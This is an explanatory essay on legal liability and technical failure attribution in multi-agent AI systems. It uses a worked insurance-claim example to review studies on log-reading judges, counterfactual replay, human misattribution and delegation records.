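Being on this list doesn't make a person liable. At each layer, an investigator asks whose decision it was, whether the decision caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. The second question includes whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Hilbert doesn't think foreseeing harm requires predicting the exact output. A company that knows its agent sometimes misreads exclusions can foresee wrongful refusals, even if it can't say which customer will get one. Applied this way, his approach would narrow the gap that AB 316 leaves open.

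It would also draw attention to the insurance manager, who appears in at least three layers through the agent's permissions, her instructions and her response to the warnings. The reviewer has no layer of his own. His missed error would probably belong under continuing care, where an investigator would have to ask whether reading more slowly was a reasonable alternative given his quota.

Hilbert doesn't claim to produce exact percentages, and he acknowledges four gaps. Several companies' contributions to one system may be hard to separate, and the evidence may be inside a system that outsiders can't examine. Later changes can remove safeguards that the original developer built in. Lawsuits take years, while a system can make millions of decisions in the meantime.

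For the first gap, he points to the US hazardous waste cleanup law, under which one polluter may have to pay the entire bill if nobody can divide the harm. For the second, he proposes that once foreseeable harm has occurred, companies should have to prove they took adequate care. Both ideas resemble parts of the EU directive. He also suggests insurance pools for harm whose cause is unclear, and more technical staff for public authorities because lawsuits are slow. These would be new policies, so the method relies on more than existing law.

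Listing five layers of contributors could also lead a jury to blame the user less. In experiments by Carro and Lagnado, people blamed the user less when a developer or a second machine was added to the story.

The strongest objection is that nobody may be able to follow the choices. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives the example of a person who assigns a task to an agent that distributes it among thousands of others. By the time they finish, he says in the Harvard Magazine article, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Petrin (2026) thinks existing corporate liability rules can mostly adapt to AI, but that rules based on one person's fault become harder to apply when systems are opaque and act independently.

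Hilbert could reply that people set the permissions and the objective before the agents start work, so an investigator can examine those choices without reconstructing every message. That reply is good when the permissions were plainly reckless. It helps much less when they looked sensible and the harm arose from an unlikely combination of steps, because the investigator then has to know what happened to say which choice caused it.

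Weinstock and two colleagues propose starting instead from medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a small dog, whose owner pays for its occasional mistakes. An AI that helps decide which emergency patients are treated first is like a dangerous dog, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. Freely copied models that nobody controls are like foxes, and dangerous agents without an owner are like wolves. The group wants agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners, and Weinstock suggests insurance pools or public funds to cover harm that nobody can trace to a person.

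The agents in the Hugging Face incident, which Harvard Magazine uses to illustrate the wolves, seem more like a dangerous dog that has slipped its lead, because everybody knows whose they were. The owner of such a dog may have to pay for a bite even if nobody can explain why it attacked. A similar rule for AI agents would let victims collect compensation without first reconstructing what thousands of agents had done.

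## How can a failure be traced when AI agents delegate to one another?

Owners who are responsible for everything their AI agents do still have to find out which agent to fix. This is harder when one agent splits a request among several others, because each receives only part of the task. An early mistake may also cause no visible harm until other agents have built on it.

Suppose the insurer replaces its claims agent with three: a planner, a worker and a checker. A customer writes that a burst pipe has flooded her kitchen. Her policy covers burst pipes but excludes floods from rivers and rain. The planner overlooks the pipe and asks the worker whether the policy covers floods. The worker correctly answers that it doesn't. The checker finds the exclusion in the policy and confirms the worker's answer, and the planner sends the customer a refusal.

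A reviewer who approved every step would have seen a reasonable question, an accurate answer and a successful check, but nobody would have asked him whether this customer should get her money.

### Approving the steps or the outcome

*Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes process-level monitoring, which follows a task's intermediate steps, from outcome-level monitoring, which covers only the result. It considers process-level monitoring essential for long or critical tasks, but warns that overseers who get too many approval requests may start approving out of habit. It suggests letting low-risk steps through and demanding a justification when the system is uncertain. In the kitchen case, the worker and the checker had no reason to be uncertain.

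Small risks also add up. If a reviewer approves 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a hidden mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%, so he has much less reason to trust the final result than any single step.

Checking the outcome would have worked better in the kitchen case, since anyone comparing the refusal with the customer's letter could have noticed the pipe. But this check comes too late if an agent has already sent an email or paid out money. The best time to compare the proposed result with the original request is probably just before anything irreversible happens.

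### Reading the log

After a task fails, developers can give the log to a language model and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer real-world questions. Of these logs, 126 came from systems assembled by an algorithm and 58 came from Magentic-One, which people designed (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026).

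Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. In the kitchen case, that is the planner's question to the worker. But people often put more of the blame on whoever acted last. The earliest error is a sensible place to start repairs, but it isn't necessarily the most blameworthy.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, find the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question:

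| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method was best at finding both the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but it found the right step less often than a random guess would have. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. Counting answers within five steps of the right one as correct raised the best score on the Magentic-One logs to 43%.

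The methods were more useful in aggregate. All three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. A company could therefore use them to decide which agent to improve first, but they would be a poor basis for blaming an agent's developer for a particular loss.

Newer methods can do much better. With its best combination of methods, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 50.0% in identifying the step. Delegation seems to be part of the difficulty. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent logs out of its test because models already attribute failures in them almost perfectly.

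Some high scores may also be misleading. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. This makes the cause unusually certain, but an artificial error can leave clues that a natural one wouldn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on labels from inserted errors beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points by detecting where one agent's reasoning stopped. When the researchers added more reasoning after that point, the models' accuracy fell by up to 99 points.

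Experts don't always agree on which mistake caused a failure. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical mistake in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120 steps, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses such ambiguity by collecting expert labels from several perspectives instead of assuming a single cause.

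### Correcting a step and trying again

Developers can use counterfactual replay to test an explanation instead of relying on a label. They restore the task to the moment before the suspected mistake, correct that step and let the agents continue. For example, they could check whether the customer would have got her money if the planner had asked about burst pipes.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to score 13 AI models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop. Each model read the log of a failed run and proposed one replacement action. The agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. If four runs with the replacement and one with the original action succeeded, the model scored 60 points.

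The best model averaged 51.3 points, though the differences between models weren't reliable. There were five failures that no model could repair. The results are good evidence that a single correction can often rescue a long task (the failed runs averaged 66 steps). But each run had only one working agent, so the test doesn't show how well replay works when agents delegate.

The uncorrected runs matter because language models don't always do the same thing twice. *MASIF* (2026) replayed failed multi-agent runs in seven set-ups. In one, which used maths problems, restarting without any correction rescued 42.1% of the failures, and correcting a step had no clear additional benefit. A developer who fixed a step there and tried again once could easily have mistaken luck for a repair. (In four of the other set-ups, corrections did help substantially more than a plain restart.)

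Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by keeping only failures that a restart fixed at most 20% of the time, which excluded 16 of 78. But occasional failures also harm people, and learning anything about their cause through replay takes many runs.

Even a seemingly perfect copy of the original situation may play out differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 moments in a simulated task where tools failed at random. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%. The saved files had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

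The copies had all matched one another, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to compare restored runs with the original and publish how often they match. The practical importance of this is uncertain, because a fixed program made the decisions in their test and the final result of the task never changed.

Replay can also give confusing answers when a failure has several causes. If the insurer's records wrongly listed the customer's policy as expired, correcting only the planner's question or only the records wouldn't get her paid, so a test that changes one step at a time would find neither at fault. When either of two corrections would have been enough, the same test finds both steps at fault. For instance, either a better question from the planner or a checker that read the customer's letter would have saved the claim. The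 degree of responsibility and the Shapley value can handle such cases, but they require testing combinations of steps. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards a repair that works, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause.

That makes cost a serious obstacle. Testing every step of a 66-step run their way would take 660 partial reruns, before trying any combinations. *MASIF* sampled 50 successful and 50 failed runs per set-up because replaying all of them would have cost too much. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a cheaper method that repeats a single decision with different information. It can show that the decision improves, but not that the whole task would then succeed. Replay also needs a realistic simulation of the outside world, because an insurer can't take back a letter that a customer has read.

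Canale and Soulis also used replay to test the approval of steps. Five AI supervisors watched runs unfold without knowing which would fail, and each could replace one irreversible action per run before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower live on the same runs. Hindsight probably explains some of this gap, since the diagnosing models saw the whole run and knew it had failed. But a small, openly available model was one of the two best live supervisors, so a company shouldn't choose an overseer by how well it diagnoses past failures.

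### When people correct the wrong thing

People also struggle to work out which agent was at fault. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval video game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, players decided how many of their five aircraft to send to defend their carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended the number for defence, and a second recommended the number for attack. The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six games.

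The advice was often poor. Players did best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less.

After a bad game, however, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late. They were significantly less likely to do so after a good game (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence, so they held aircraft back from attacks without fixing how they defended. Similarly, an insurance manager who hears about wrongful refusals months later could replace the checking model and leave the planner alone.

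The experiment is only modest evidence that delay or having several advisers causes such mistakes, because no comparison group got immediate feedback or a single adviser, and players could follow the score during the game. Parakh and Feigh also inferred what players blamed from their next moves. They asked players about each adviser's mistakes but didn't analyse the answers. The best strategy was the one that scored highest in these games, so it may not have been the best possible.

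A 2025 study by Brailsford and colleagues found that people tend to share responsibility after good outcomes but hold a single party responsible for bad ones, though not consistently the human or the AI. In a long chain of agents, this tendency could lead people to settle on one culprit too early.

### Do AI judges divide blame as people do?

Models that read failure logs, which researchers call "judges", usually have to name one agent and one step, and they score a point if they match the label. Unlike jurors, they can't give the planner 60% of the blame and the checker 40%, or decide that nobody deserves any. The benchmarks therefore measure whether models agree with a label about causes, not whether they divide moral blame as people do.

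The closest evidence comes from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), in which GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 7%. This may be because the web-browsing agent causes the most failures in that system, so a model can often be right by naming it without understanding what went wrong. A human manager may likewise blame an employee who has a bad reputation. But people would have to judge the same cases to show whether the models share this bias.

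### Records and a party who answers for each link

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes making failures easier to trace by setting rules before the work starts. An agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result, and should split it into smaller pieces if nobody can. Each agent would check the work of the agent it delegated to, sign a report and pass it up the chain. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom.

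Liability follows the same chain. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A can hold B answerable for C's mistakes, and B can then try to recover the loss from C. At certain points, called liability firebreaks in the paper, an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. An AI's promise to pay gives little assurance by itself, so the paper also proposes that delegates put down a deposit that they can lose in a dispute. In practice, a person or company would have to provide the money.

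Srinivasan (2026) wants regulators to require similar records, which would identify the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer at each handoff. She also thinks legislators should settle how to divide liability when agents from several developers work together without direct human approval. They could make every developer liable for the whole loss, divide it by fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. The last option would give that developer a strong reason to test how the agents work together, though it might be unfair if another company's agent had hidden reliability problems.

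*AESP* (2026) describes the framework in *Intelligent AI Delegation* as conceptual and matches its parts to mechanisms in a proposed payment system for agents. This shows how someone might build the framework, but not that it makes blame more accurate. The case for better records has some experimental support. Canale and Soulis report that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that full records and reproducible environments improve failure attribution.

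| Idea | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Have a model read the log | Tested on benchmarks. One newer combination of methods found the right step in 50% of cases. |
| Correct a step and replay the task | Tested in simulations. Often works for failures that recur reliably. |
| Keep full records of what agents did | Some evidence that they help models trace failures. |
| Signed reports, deposits and liability firebreaks | Proposed, with implementation left open. |
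| Liability rules for agents from several developers | Proposed. |

Signed reports would have shown an investigator in the kitchen case that the planner asked the wrong question, but they wouldn't have prevented the refusal. The worker could honestly have signed its answer, and the checker its confirmation. Splitting work into pieces that are easy to verify could make this kind of mistake more common, because every piece can pass its check while nobody looks at the customer's letter again.
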